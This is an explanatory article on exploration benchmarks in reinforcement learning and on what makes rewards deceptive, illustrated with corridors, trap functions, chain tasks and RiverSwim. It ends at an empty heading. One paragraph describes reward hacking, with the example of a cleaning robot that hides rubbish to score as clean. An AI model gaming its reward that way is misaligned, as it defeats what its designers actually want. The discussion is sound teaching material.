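# Exploration benchmarks in reinforcement learning and how well they test deceptive rewards

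## Exploration in reinforcement learning and how benchmarks measure it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Because it does not know at the start where the rewards are, it must explore, which means spending some of its time on actions whose results it cannot yet predict. An exploration benchmark is an environment, with rules for running and scoring agents in it, that tests whether an agent can find good behaviour it has not yet seen. Benchmarks range from short chains of states to Atari games and mazes that an algorithm generates anew for each episode. Many are hard because rewards are rare, and some because they contain a deceptive reward, which is a correct reward whose easily found part leads the agent away from the best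 behaviour.

### States, rewards and values

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Long-Term Visitation Value for Deep Exploration in Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Parisi, Tateo and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, μ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the reward for doing so, and μ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's behaviour is a policy π(a | s), the probability that it chooses action a in state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

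The quantity to maximise is the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones weigh less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

A value function gives the expected return. Vπ(s) = E[G | s₀ = s] is the expected return from state s under policy π, and Qπ(s, a) = E[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a] is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows π. An agent that knew Q∗, the Q-function of the best policy, could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q∗ value in each state.

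Q-learning estimates Q∗ from experience. In a tabular environment, one with so few states and actions that their values fit in a table, the agent keeps one entry per state–action pair and changes it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and η is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the difference between the new and old estimates. The new estimate combines the reward just received with the highest current value estimate for the next state. The estimates converge to Q∗ if the agent visits every state–action pair infinitely often and the learning rate decreases suitably.

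That condition is important, as a small example in Murphy shows. A corridor has three cells and an exit at each end, and only the bottom exit gives a reward of 1. The table starts at zero, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. When the agent first leaves through the bottom exit, the entry for that last step becomes 1. In the next episode the entry one cell further back becomes 0.9, and in the one after that the entry for the top cell becomes 0.81. Before the agent first reaches the reward, every update leaves the table at zero, because the rule only carries a known reward back to earlier states and has no means of finding one.

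At each step, the agent can exploit by taking the action it currently estimates to be best, or explore, giving up reward now for a chance to learn of something better. In principle, it can solve this problem exactly by treating its beliefs about the environment as part of the state and planning over everything those beliefs might become. But this takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Even for n slot machines and h pulls, Murphy puts the number of belief states on the order of h²ⁿ, which is 10⁴⁰ for ten machines and 100 pulls. Practical agents therefore use rules that require less computation.

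### Ways of exploring

Epsilon-greedy exploration takes the least computation. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action that looks best, and with probability ε it takes a random one. Designers usually start ε high and lower it over time. Researchers use the term dithering for adding random actions to the current policy in this way. It works when short random sequences of actions tend to reach a reward. Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor where it does badly. A small treasure lies one step to the left of the start and the most valuable one lies N cells to the right, while any move up or down sends the agent back to the start. Random play needs 4ᴺ attempts on average to reach the far treasure, which is more than a million for N = 10. If ε falls too quickly, the agent settles on the near treasure before it finds the far one.

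Optimistic initialisation changes the starting values instead. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) applies it to Q-learning by filling the table with large numbers. Suppose no return can exceed 1 and every entry starts at 10. Each time the agent tries an action, that action's entry drops while the untried ones stay at 10, so a greedy agent tries those next. The effect extends over several steps because the maximum in the Q-learning update keeps a state's value high while any of its actions remains untried, which raises the value of actions leading to that state. This produces deep exploration, in which the agent takes several coordinated actions to reach and learn about distant states. The general principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty, underlies many of the algorithms with proven guarantees in tabular environments. The effect is weaker with neural networks, because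 updating the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others, and the initial optimism about a state can fade before the agent reaches it. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to keep estimates high until the first visit, and shows in a controlled test that existing methods lack this property.

Count-based methods give a bonus to actions the agent has rarely taken. If n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, it can learn from an augmented reward r + α/√n(s, a), where α sets the size of the bonus. It can instead use the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which leaves the reward unchanged and chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + κ√(2 log N(s) / n(s, a)), where N(s) is the total count over all actions in that state and κ is a scale. Parisi and colleagues point out that the reward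 bonus needs optimistic initial values. If the Q-values start at zero, the first action to earn a bonus looks better than the untried ones, so the agent repeats it. UCB avoids this problem but uses only the counts in the current state, so once the agent has tried every action there, it may pick a rarely used one that only moves it into a wall. Counting also fails with images, because most states occur at most once. Pseudo-counts address this by using a model of how common similar images have been.

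Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced counting with prediction. Their method, RND, uses two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers, and its squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², is the exploration bonus. The error is small for observations like those the predictor has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. If the bonus instead came from errors in predicting the next observation, it would never disappear where outcomes are random, and an agent could get stuck watching something like television static. RND removes that source of error because f(x) is fully determined by the present observation, though novelty bonuses can mislead an agent in other ways. On *Montezuma's Revenge*,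 an Atari game with very rare rewards, agents that received the RND bonus but no game reward consistently found more than half of the rooms.

A different approach bases exploration on uncertainty about values. In posterior sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments, draws one at the start of each episode, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. Keeping one guess for a whole episode produces the coordinated behaviour that dithering lacks. Bootstrapped DQN approximates this with an ensemble of Q-functions, each a neural network trained on a somewhat different sample of the data (DQN, the deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table). The agent picks one member per episode and acts greedily on it. The members' estimates agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, which varies the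 agent's behaviour. When rewards are sparse, however, the members may all be trained only on zero rewards and their estimates may agree too early, so later versions add a fixed random network to each member to keep the estimates different. *ReversedQ* (2026) cites experiments in which posterior sampling outperformed a leading UCB method, even though theoretical understanding of posterior sampling came later than its practical success.

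### What a benchmark fixes besides the environment

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) defines an experiment as a set of environments, a fixed procedure for interacting with them, and a fixed analysis that turns behaviour into results. Its collection of small diagnostic tasks, bsuite, specifies all three because researchers could otherwise run the same environment in ways that make their results impossible to compare.

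The interaction budget is the amount of experience the agent may collect. It is 10,000 episodes in Deep Sea, bsuite's grid task for deep exploration, while most of the RND experiments used 1.97 billion frames of play. Different budgets favor different methods, and the budget can also affect which games a benchmark includes. Atari-100k allows 100,000 steps and includes only 26 games, all of which the learning algorithms of 2019 could already solve. As Murphy notes, this leaves out games like *Montezuma's Revenge*, which need more exploration and hence more data. A good result on Atari-100k is therefore weak evidence that an agent can explore well.

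A benchmark also needs a rule that turns behaviour into a score. For a memory task in bsuite, Osband and colleagues report the percentage of runs in which the agent's shortfall from perfect play is less than 75% of a random policy's. Combining scores from several environments also requires a common scale and a set of weights, and Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) warn in *Position* that the choice of weights alone can put an algorithm in first place. The type of average matters especially for exploration, where runs often either find the reward or miss it. Murphy relays a common recommendation to report the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. If one run in five finds a reward worth 1 and the others get nothing, the ordinary mean is 0.2 and the interquartile mean is zero.

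Both agents and environments involve chance, so researchers repeat each run with different random seeds. Jordan and colleagues tested how many repetitions a reliable comparison needs, using eight algorithms and fourteen classic environments, with about 334,000 runs of each algorithm-environment pairing as the ground truth. Highly cited papers often use one, three or five seeds, but Jordan and colleagues conclude that at least 100 per pairing are necessary before the usual confidence intervals can be trusted. Even at 100 seeds, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on scores that mostly lie between 0 and 1. Their environments were not chosen for hard exploration, but rare successes would if anything make the problem worse, because an agent that succeeds in one run out of five on average will fail in all of five runs about a third of the time.

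Finally, exploration results depend on whether the agent can reset to saved states. An ordinary agent must begin every episode at the start, but Go-Explore keeps an archive of interesting states and can restore the environment to one of them to explore from there. In the corridor of Parisi and colleagues, an agent that could restore the furthest cell it had reached would need about four random moves for each new cell, or 40 moves for ten cells, whereas random play from the start needs a million attempts. Restoring states is legitimate when a simulator is available, but it changes the task. Burda and colleagues accordingly restricted their claim of better than average human performance on *Montezuma's Revenge* to methods without demonstrations or access to the game's underlying state.

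### Return, regret and coverage

Most studies score an agent by its final return, the expected return of its policy when the training budget runs out. This score does not penalize the agent for reward it lost while learning.

Regret counts exactly those losses. Over T steps it is the expected sum of the differences between the rewards of the best policy and the rewards the agent actually received:

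Regret(T) = E [ (r∗₁ − r₁) + (r∗₂ − r₂) + … + (r∗ᴛ − rᴛ) ]

In tabular environments, the best achievable worst-case regret grows roughly as √(HSAT), where H is the number of steps per episode and S and A are now the numbers of states and actions. Because this regret grows with the square root of T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent stuck on an inferior policy loses the same amount in every episode, so its regret grows linearly.

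Coverage is the share of states the agent has visited, regardless of the reward it earned. In large games, researchers use a coarser count, such as the number of rooms visited.

A three-by-three grid from Parisi and colleagues shows how these scores can conflict. The agent starts in the top left corner. A reward of 1 lies in the bottom left corner and a reward of 2 in the bottom right, and an episode ends when the agent collects either reward or has taken five steps. The centre cell is a trap that is nearly impossible to leave. Two hypothetical agents each have a budget of 100 episodes, with no discounting. Agent A walks straight down to the reward of 1 in its first episode and repeats this in every later episode. Agent B wanders for 60 episodes and collects nothing, then finds the route along the top and right edges to the reward of 2 and follows it for the remaining 40.

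| Score after 100 episodes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Final return | 1 | 2 |
| Regret | 100 | 120 |
| Cells visited | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

B scores better on final return and coverage, but A, which settled on the smaller reward, scores better on regret. The ranking by regret depends on the number of episodes. A's regret grows by 1 in every further episode and B's stays the same, so B has the lower regret from episode 121 onwards. A benchmark that measures regret over too short a run will give the better score to the agent that stopped exploring.

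An agent can also explore more without earning a higher return. If B had kept wandering, it would still have covered seven cells but ended with a return of zero. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues found that agents explored more rooms but earned a similar mean return when novelty bonuses continued past "game over" instead of ending with the episode. *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures* (2024) reports a sharper contrast in grid environments with sparse rewards, where policies that were almost equal in how evenly they spread their visits achieved very different returns.

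## What makes a reward deceptive

Agent A in the three-by-three grid settled on the reward of 1 because it came across that reward first. The reward function was correct, since the far corner really was worth more, but its easily found part led the agent away from the policy with the highest return. That is what makes a reward deceptive. *Superstition in the Network* (2019), which tests deep reinforcement learning on games of this kind, gives a typical mechanism: the agent learns to take an action that produces early rewards, and this curtails further exploration. (The phrase "deceptive reinforcement learning" also names a different subject, the study of agents that hide their reward function from observers, as in the work of Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*.)

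### A corridor of six steps

Suppose an agent stands at the start of a corridor and can go left or right. Going left on the first step gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going right six times in a row gives 10. Going left on any later step ends the episode with 0.

An agent that chooses uniformly at random finds the 10 with probability (1/2)⁶, or in 1 episode in 64. A Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero, and which breaks ties at random, does equally well at first because all its entries are equal. Once it has received the 1, left looks best at the start. With ε = 0.1, the agent acts at random one time in ten, and half of those actions go right, so it goes right from the start with probability 0.05. Its entries for the other five choices are still equal, so it gets through them with probability 1/32. Its chance of finding the 10 is now 1 in 640, ten times lower than before it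 learned about the 1.

If each move to the right also carries a penalty of 0.1, the best policy is still to go right, for a total of 9.4. But wherever the agent has tried going right, the entry for that action is now negative, while the entry for left is zero (or 1 at the start). So it goes right there only 5% of the time. The sixth step is an exception, because an agent that hasn't found the 10 has never gone right there. The two actions are still tied, so it goes right half the time. The chance of going right six times in a row is therefore 0.05⁵ × 1/2, or 1 in 6.4 million. A neural network may generalise the penalty from the first five steps to the sixth, which would reduce the chance to 0.05⁶, or 1 in 64 million.

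| What the epsilon-greedy agent has learned | Chance of finding the 10 in one episode |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (same as random play) | 1 in 64 |
| Left pays 1 | 1 in 640 |
| Left pays 1, and right has a cost at the first five steps | 1 in 6.4 million |
| The same, with the cost generalised to the sixth step | 1 in 64 million |

bsuite allows 10,000 episodes for Deep Sea. Over that many episodes, an agent with a 1 in 640 chance of success per episode is almost certain to succeed at least once, while an agent with a 1 in 6.4 million chance per episode has only about a 0.16% chance of doing so. Lowering ε over time makes success less likely. Halving ε halves the chance per episode in the version without costs, but divides it by 32 in the version with costs, because the agent then needs five unlikely actions in one episode.

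The table also suggests a practical test. A reward is deceptive for a given learner if learning from the early rewards lowers that learner's chance of finding the best policy.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, found the same effect in neural networks. In one of their tasks, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, so it must try tiles and remember which were safe. The basic reward is 1 for reaching the goal. One variant adds a reward for stepping back onto known tiles, totalling at most 0.1 over a full 128-step episode. Another subtracts 1/128 for each step off the path. According to the paper, neither change alters the best policy. The success rates below are for one of the six network types tested, with and without E3B, an exploration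 bonus for observations unlike earlier ones in the same episode.

| Reward | Success without bonus | Success with E3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| With tiny rewards for known tiles | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| With a penalty for leaving the path | 0.00 | 0.58 |

With the penalty and no bonus, all six types ended at zero. They kept moving until time ran out, but only among tiles they had found to be safe. A similar penalty in a second environment did not cause this collapse, which Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute to the agent having nowhere to stay without being penalized. A penalty on exploring seems to do the most harm when the agent can do something else for little or no penalty.

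### Sparse, delayed, noisy and misspecified rewards

A sparse reward is zero at almost every step. The corridor becomes an example if going left at the start gives no reward and moving right has no penalty. The values in the agent's table then stay at zero, and its chance of finding the reward of 10 stays at 1 in 64 until it succeeds. The search may be long, but learning does not make it longer. Parisi and colleagues likewise distinguish sparsity, which concerns how often rewards come, from "distractors", which are rewards that create inferior policies on which learning can settle. A distractor is usually a small, easily reached reward that makes a worse policy look best until the agent finds a larger reward.

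Deceptive rewards can also be dense. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) describes a simulated four-legged robot that is penalized at every step for its distance from a goal behind a barrier. Moving straight ahead improves the reward at first but leads to an inferior policy, because the robot has to go around the barrier. The paper attributes deceptive rewards in general to agents learning only from data they gather themselves.

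A delayed reward is difficult because the agent must connect it to the action that earned it. Suppose one move to the right carried the agent through the whole corridor automatically, and moving left gave no reward. Random play would reach the reward of 10 in about half of episodes, but the agent would still have to learn that an action six steps earlier had earned it. Delay becomes part of a deception when a different action gives a smaller reward sooner.

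A noisy reward varies at random around its mean. If the far end of the corridor gave a reward of either 0 or 20 with equal probability, an agent that kept going there would learn that it was worth 10 on average. Noise can still leave an agent stuck through bad luck. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, recall a classic case in which an agent tries several slot machines once each and then always plays the one with the highest average. If the best machine happens to pay 0 and another pays 1, the agent never returns to the best one. The agent may have better luck in another run, but the left exit of the corridor gives a reward of 1 in every run.

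A misspecified reward does not express what its designer wanted, so maximising it is a mistake. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for visible cleanliness and may hide the rubbish instead of disposing of it. Singha uses the term "reward hacking" when the proxy reward, which the agent receives, greatly exceeds the true reward for some state and action.

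The same extra reward can be deceptive or misspecified, depending on its size. Parisi and colleagues mention a robot that should collect and deliver items and gets extra reward for being near them. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, which is enough for ten deliveries with a reward of 1 each, and a robot that delivers spends half its steps near the items. If the extra reward is 0.05 per step, delivering earns 12.5 and standing still beside the items earns 5. The extra reward is then deceptive at worst, and a robot that explores enough will learn to deliver. If the extra reward is 0.5 per step, delivering earns 35 and standing still earns 50. The reward is then misspecified, and better exploration only helps the robot learn to stand still.

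### Trap functions and inadmissible heuristics

The idea of deception comes from research on genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of bits, and scores each with a fitness function. It then builds the next population by recombining and mutating the better ones. This works well if short fragments that score well on average also belong to the best string. Around 1990, researchers studied functions where fragments that score well on average do not belong to the best string. *Fundamental Principles of Deception in Genetic Search* (Whitley, 1990) is an early theoretical treatment. The standard example is the trap function, which *Multiobjective hBOA, Clustering, and Scalability* credits to Ackley (1987) and to Deb and Goldberg (1991).

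A trap function depends only on u, the number of ones in a string of k bits. A simple version appears in *A Multifactorial Optimization Paradigm for Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm* (2020):

f(u) = k if u = k, and f(u) = k − 1 − u otherwise.

With four bits, 0000 scores 3. Each additional one lowers the score by 1, down to 0 for three ones, and then 1111 scores 4. The corridor with costs has much the same shape, with moves to the right in place of ones. To see why recombination fails here too, consider the average score of all strings that share a fragment, writing a question mark for a bit that may take either value:

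| Bits fixed | Fragment of the best string | Average score | Opposite fragment | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1??? | 1.125 | 0??? | 1.5 |
| 2 | 11?? | 1.25 | 00?? | 2 |
| 3 | 111? | 2 | 000? | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1111 | 4 | 0000 | 3 |

Fragments of zeros have the higher average at every length shorter than the whole string. Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993), in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, call a string like 0000 the deceptive attractor. They note that if a fully deceptive function has a single best string, the attractor must be that string's complement.

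A local optimum alone is not enough for deception in this sense. The general trap function in *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (2024) has two slopes that meet at a turning point z:

f(u) = (a/z)(z − u) if u ≤ z, and f(u) = (b/(k − z))(u − z) otherwise.

Here a is the height of the local optimum and b is the height of the global optimum. Setting k = 4, a = 3, b = 4 and z = 3 gives the function in the table. If z is 2, 0000 is still a local optimum, but 1??? averages 1.44 and 0??? averages only 1.19, so the single-bit fragments lead toward the global optimum.

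The best string's score also must not be too high, or the trap stops being deceptive. Deb and colleagues give a condition that, for the four-bit trap, requires the score of 0000 plus that of a neighbour (3 + 2) to exceed the score of 1111 plus that of a neighbour (4 + 0). If 1111 scored more than 5, the fragment 111? would have a higher average than the fragment 000?. In the corridor, a larger reward does not remove the deception, because raising the 10 to 1,000 has no effect on an epsilon-greedy agent that has never reached it.

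Harder tests join m traps end to end and add up their scores, which creates 2ᵐ − 1 local optima besides the best string, or 1,023 for ten traps. Reinforcement learning problems can be hard without being deceptive, although some researchers equated difficulty with deception, and Das and Whitley (1991) titled a paper *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. A corridor of 30 steps with a single reward at the end contains no deception, but random play finds the reward about once in a billion episodes.

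*Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to video games. It suggests treating the reward as a heuristic for how close an agent is to the best policy, and describes a deceptive reward as an inadmissible heuristic. The term comes from pathfinding, where algorithms such as A* estimate the remaining distance from each point. An estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true distance, and A* then finds the shortest path. An inadmissible estimate can make a good path look so long that the algorithm returns a worse one. For an agent that maximises reward instead of minimising distance, the corresponding error is to undervalue a good action. A table that starts at zero leads to this error in the corridor, because the first move to the right has a value of 0 when it could lead to 10. Optimistic initialisation avoids the error by starting every value too high.

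The comparison is not exact, because the reward of 1 is part of what the agent should maximise, whereas a heuristic is only an estimate. The agent is misled because it uses the rewards it has found as a guide to those it has not found.

### Greed, smoothness and generality

Most agents can't try everything, so they rely on assumptions about where good behaviour is likely to be. Anderson and colleagues sort deceptive games into three kinds of trap, according to which assumption fails.

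The greed trap offers a small early reward that, once taken, makes a larger, later one unreachable. It is aimed at agents that consider only the near future and assume that local rewards will lead them to the global maximum. In the corridor, which is a greed trap, an agent that knows the rules sees only the reward of 1 if it looks five steps ahead, but sees both the 1 and the 10 if it looks six steps ahead.

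Other agents look far enough ahead but sample only some of the possible futures. They rely on good solutions lying close to other good solutions. Genetic algorithms depend on this smoothness, and so does Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many continuations and concentrates on the branches that have gone well. In a smoothness trap, the best solution lies among many bad ones, such as a valuable route past deadly hazards. The corridor is partly a smoothness trap too, since random play after a first move to the right earns only 0.31 on average.

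The generality trap catches agents that turn particular experiences into rules. If food has always given points, it is sensible to keep eating, but in one of the games the tenth piece kills the player. An agent that has formed a rule about food will probably have trouble with this, while one that simulates each move separately may not. Deep reinforcement learning seems especially vulnerable because neural networks constantly generalise from one state to another. In the corridor, this lowers the odds from 1 in 6.4 million to 1 in 64 million, because after five penalised moves with no reward, the network predicts the same for the sixth.

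Anderson and colleagues do not consider this list complete, and some of their own games combine several traps.

### Deception depends on the learner

Anderson and colleagues conclude that if every trap relies on an assumption, a reward that misleads one algorithm may be harmless to another. They argue that a game's difficulty is, at least in part, well defined only for a particular agent. In one of their games, the program that ranked first overall among 36 took the intended path in 2 of 10 runs, while a simple greedy search that ranked 33rd overall took it in 9.

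*Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020) gives a cleaner demonstration. A basic evolutionary algorithm keeps one string, changes some of its bits at random, and accepts the result if the score is no worse. On a trap function with s bits, its expected running time grows as sˢ. The paper also tests a version that prefers strings whose scores, good or bad, have come up least often so far. Over 3,333 runs, this version solved the trap function about as quickly as the easy problem of finding a string of all ones. Trap functions are built to defeat algorithms that follow improving scores, which this version does not do. They are hard only for algorithms that share the assumption they target. This weakens the case for using them as universal tests, although *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* describes such adversarial functions as in some sense the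 stiffest test of an algorithm.

Whether a reward is deceptive can depend on an agent's settings as well as its algorithm. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Inflation*, scaled rewards up during training, which gives recent experience more weight. They tested tabular Q-learning on a grid with an easily reached small reward and a larger one that was harder to reach. At high rates of inflation, the agent ended up at the small reward more often, but this happened less when ε decayed more slowly.

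Optimistic initialisation is enough for the agent to find the reward of 10 at the end of the corridor. If every entry in the value table starts at 20, with a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, each episode either permanently rules out one of the six left moves or reaches the end. The agent therefore finds the reward by the seventh episode at the latest, and the small penalty for moving right doesn't change this.

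Anderson and colleagues also claim that an agent with unlimited computation could not be deceived, because it could examine every sequence of actions and choose the best. This is correct for the agents they consider, which know the current state and the rules of the game. In the corridor, such an agent needs to examine at most 64 sequences.

A learner that does not know the rules is in a different position. Slivkins and colleagues studied a greedy learner that always takes the action that looks best according to its data. They assumed that it could fit its model to the data perfectly, which sets computation aside. What matters then is whether there is a "decoy", an alternative reward function f_dec that the learner considers possible. Let a_dec be the best action under f_dec, f∗ the true reward function and a∗ the truly best action. Then f_dec is a decoy if

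f_dec(a_dec) = f∗(a_dec) < f∗(a∗).

The decoy correctly predicts the reward of a_dec, the action it recommends, and is wrong only about other actions. A learner that believes the decoy will therefore keep taking a_dec and keep receiving rewards that match its predictions. Slivkins and colleagues proved that with finitely many possible reward functions, the greedy learner can get stuck forever if there is a decoy, and otherwise its average loss per step shrinks to zero. The probability of getting stuck may be very small, because their learner starts with one noisy sample of every action and gets stuck only if these samples mislead it. They extend the result to episodic reinforcement learning.

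In the corridor, the decoy is a world in which going left gives a reward of 1 and going right six times gives nothing. An agent that always goes left gets the same data in that world as in the real one, so it can't tell the two apart however much computation it does. It could do so with additional knowledge. For example, if it knew that the two rewards add up to 11, it could infer from receiving the 1 that the other was 10.

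However, computation can help a learner decide whether to explore. Suppose the agent believes with probability p that six moves to the right give a reward of 10, and otherwise expects nothing from them. It has N episodes left. If it tries the moves once and fails, it loses a reward of 1. If it succeeds, it gains an extra 9 in each of the N episodes. Trying is worthwhile if 9Np > 1 − p, or p > 1/(9N + 1). With 100 episodes left, a probability of just over 0.1% is enough. An agent that plans this way gives up the 10 only if it thinks the 10 is very unlikely or has little time left to benefit from it. With unlimited computation, it would make the best choice given its beliefs, but that choice could still turn out badly. The claim that computation removes deception therefore holds only for agents that already know the rules.

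### Five reward patterns to look for

Whether a reward is deceptive depends on the learner, so we check which patterns a benchmark's rewards contain and whether these are likely to mislead common algorithms, rather than simply dividing benchmarks into deceptive and harmless ones. We judge every benchmark by the five patterns below. The corridor with costs contains the first three, and small changes would add the other two.

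| Pattern | Example in the corridor | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Near distractor | Going left at the start pays 1 | The best reward found so far is the best there is |
| Cost along the good path | Each move to the right costs 0.1 | An action that loses reward now is a bad action |
| Irreversible choice | Taking the 1 ends the episode | Taking a small reward leaves the larger one available |
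| Reward whose value changes | An object at the start pays 1 at once, or 12 if the agent first lets it grow | An object is always worth what it paid last time |
| Danger around the best solution | Going left after the first step costs 5 | Good behaviour lies close to other good behaviour |

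## Chains, locks and Deep Sea

Researchers have tested theories of exploration in environments not much larger than the six-step corridor. With so few states, they can calculate the best policy exactly and see what an agent has settled on instead. Several of these tasks place a small reward near the start or pay the agent for a wrong move. Deep Sea, the best known of the exploration tasks in bsuite, has no rival reward and relies on very small costs. (Colosseum, a later benchmark, includes its own versions of some of these tasks.)

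### The chain and the loop

In *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998), Dearden, Friedman and Russell tested several learners on a five-state chain that they credit to Meuleau and Bourgine. The agent has two actions. Action a moves it one state forward with no reward, except in state 5, where it stays in place and receives 10. Action b gives a reward of 2 and sends the agent back to state 1 from any state. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and takes the opposite action. There are no episodes, so a run continues for thousands of steps.

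The best policy is always to choose a, which means giving up a reward of 2 at each step on the way to the 10. The agent is in state 5 exactly when its last four moves were all forward. If it always chooses a, this has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the average reward per step is 0.41 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.68. The same calculation works for other policies:

| Policy | Chance of collecting the 10 at a given step | Average reward per 1,000 steps |
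|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 in 3 | 3,677 |
| Random | 1 in 32 | 1,313 |
| Always b | 1 in 3,125 | 1,603 |

The reward of 2 is a near distractor. An agent that has learned to choose b collects the reward of 10 about one-hundredth as often as one that acts at random. Early learning therefore makes success less likely, so the chain is deceptive by that test.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, Strens (2000) ran each learner on the same chain 256 times. Q-learning with occasional random actions earned 1,594 in its first 1,000 steps and 1,602 in its eighth 1,000, almost exactly what an agent earns by always choosing b. The Q-learning agent had probably found the larger reward, since slips alone take an agent that always chooses b to state 5 about 1.6 times per 1,000 steps. But the learning rate and the share of random actions both started at 0.02 and fell to zero, so each visit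 corrected a table entry by at most 2% of its error. An agent can therefore keep choosing a distractor even after finding something better, because it returns to the better option too rarely to learn its value.

Strens's method, an early form of posterior sampling that drew a new sample whenever the agent entered the start state, earned a reward of 3,158 in the first 1,000 steps and 3,611 in the next 1,000.

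In Dearden and colleagues' experiments, an uncertainty bonus did not help when it covered only the actions available in the current state. Interval estimation, which uses such a bonus, earned 1,523 and then 1,543. A related method, IEQL+, also passes the bonus back to earlier states, so an agent can head for distant states it knows little about. It earned 2,344 and then 2,557.

Both papers also used a task with two five-step loops that share a start state. If the agent chooses a at the start, it enters a loop that gives a reward of 1 whatever it does next. The other loop gives a reward of 2, but the agent must choose b four times in a row, and a wrong move sends it back to the start with no reward. Over 1,000 steps, repeating the better loop yields 400 and repeating the lesser one yields 200. Dearden and colleagues tried Boltzmann exploration, which picks actions at random but favours those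 with higher estimated values. In the second 1,000 steps, the agent received exactly 200 in all ten runs, so every run had settled on the lesser loop.

Q-learning with occasional random actions did no better in that study, earning 198 over the same period, but it earned 392 in Strens. The task and the basic algorithm were the same, so the difference presumably comes from the settings.

### RiverSwim

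Osband and colleagues list RiverSwim among the earlier diagnostic tasks for exploration. The original version has six states in a row, and the agent starts near the left end. Swimming left, with the current, always succeeds and earns a reward of 5 at the leftmost state. Swimming right usually leaves the agent where it is, sometimes moves it one state forward, and less often moves it back. At the rightmost state, swimming right can earn a reward of 10,000.

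In RiverSwim, the reward of 5 is a nearby distractor from a reward 2,000 times larger. The task would be difficult even without the distractor, because moves to the left always succeed and moves to the right often fail, so an agent that acts at random drifts downstream.

Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, uses a gentler version, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. Between the ends, swimming right moves the agent forward with probability 0.6, leaves it in place with probability 0.3 and carries it back with probability 0.1. The rewards are 0.05 and 1, and each episode lasts 50 steps, starting from the leftmost state. Let u and d be the chances of moving up or down the river in one step, and let h(s) be the average number of steps the agent needs to get from state s to state s + 1. Then

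h(s) = (1 + d · h(s − 1)) / u, with h(0) = 1/u.

For random play, u is 0.3 and d is 0.55, and the five values of h add up to an average of about 153 steps to reach the far end, ignoring the resets between episodes. If the agent has learned to prefer swimming left in every state and acts at random one time in ten, u is 0.03, d is 0.955, and the average is about 36 million steps.

Success therefore depends on whether the agent finds the prize before it commits to the small reward. Three or four episodes of random play would often be enough to find it. This may be why ordinary DQN solved the task in an average of 44 episodes in Vashishtha's results, even though the paper describes epsilon-greedy agents as staying at the small reward and failing to reach the far end. Posterior sampling needed only 7 episodes.

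Vashishtha's own agent, DP-DQN, trains a Q-network on a mixture of real experience and invented transitions with random rewards. The invented rewards represent the agent's assumptions about untried actions. When these rewards averaged zero, the agent solved RiverSwim in 27 episodes on average. When they averaged −1, it stayed at the small reward in 80% of runs, because 0.05 was higher than any reward it expected upstream.

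The same paper includes a ten-state corridor in which leaving at once gives a reward of 0.01 and going right all the way gives 1. DP-DQN had a total regret of 153, compared with 681 for Bootstrapped DQN and 1,421 for DQN. However, its invented transitions moved the agent along the corridor correctly and gave a reward of about 1 for going right and about 0 for going left. The agent therefore began with the right answer, so finding the larger reward in the first episode of every run is little evidence of how well it explores.

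### Combination locks

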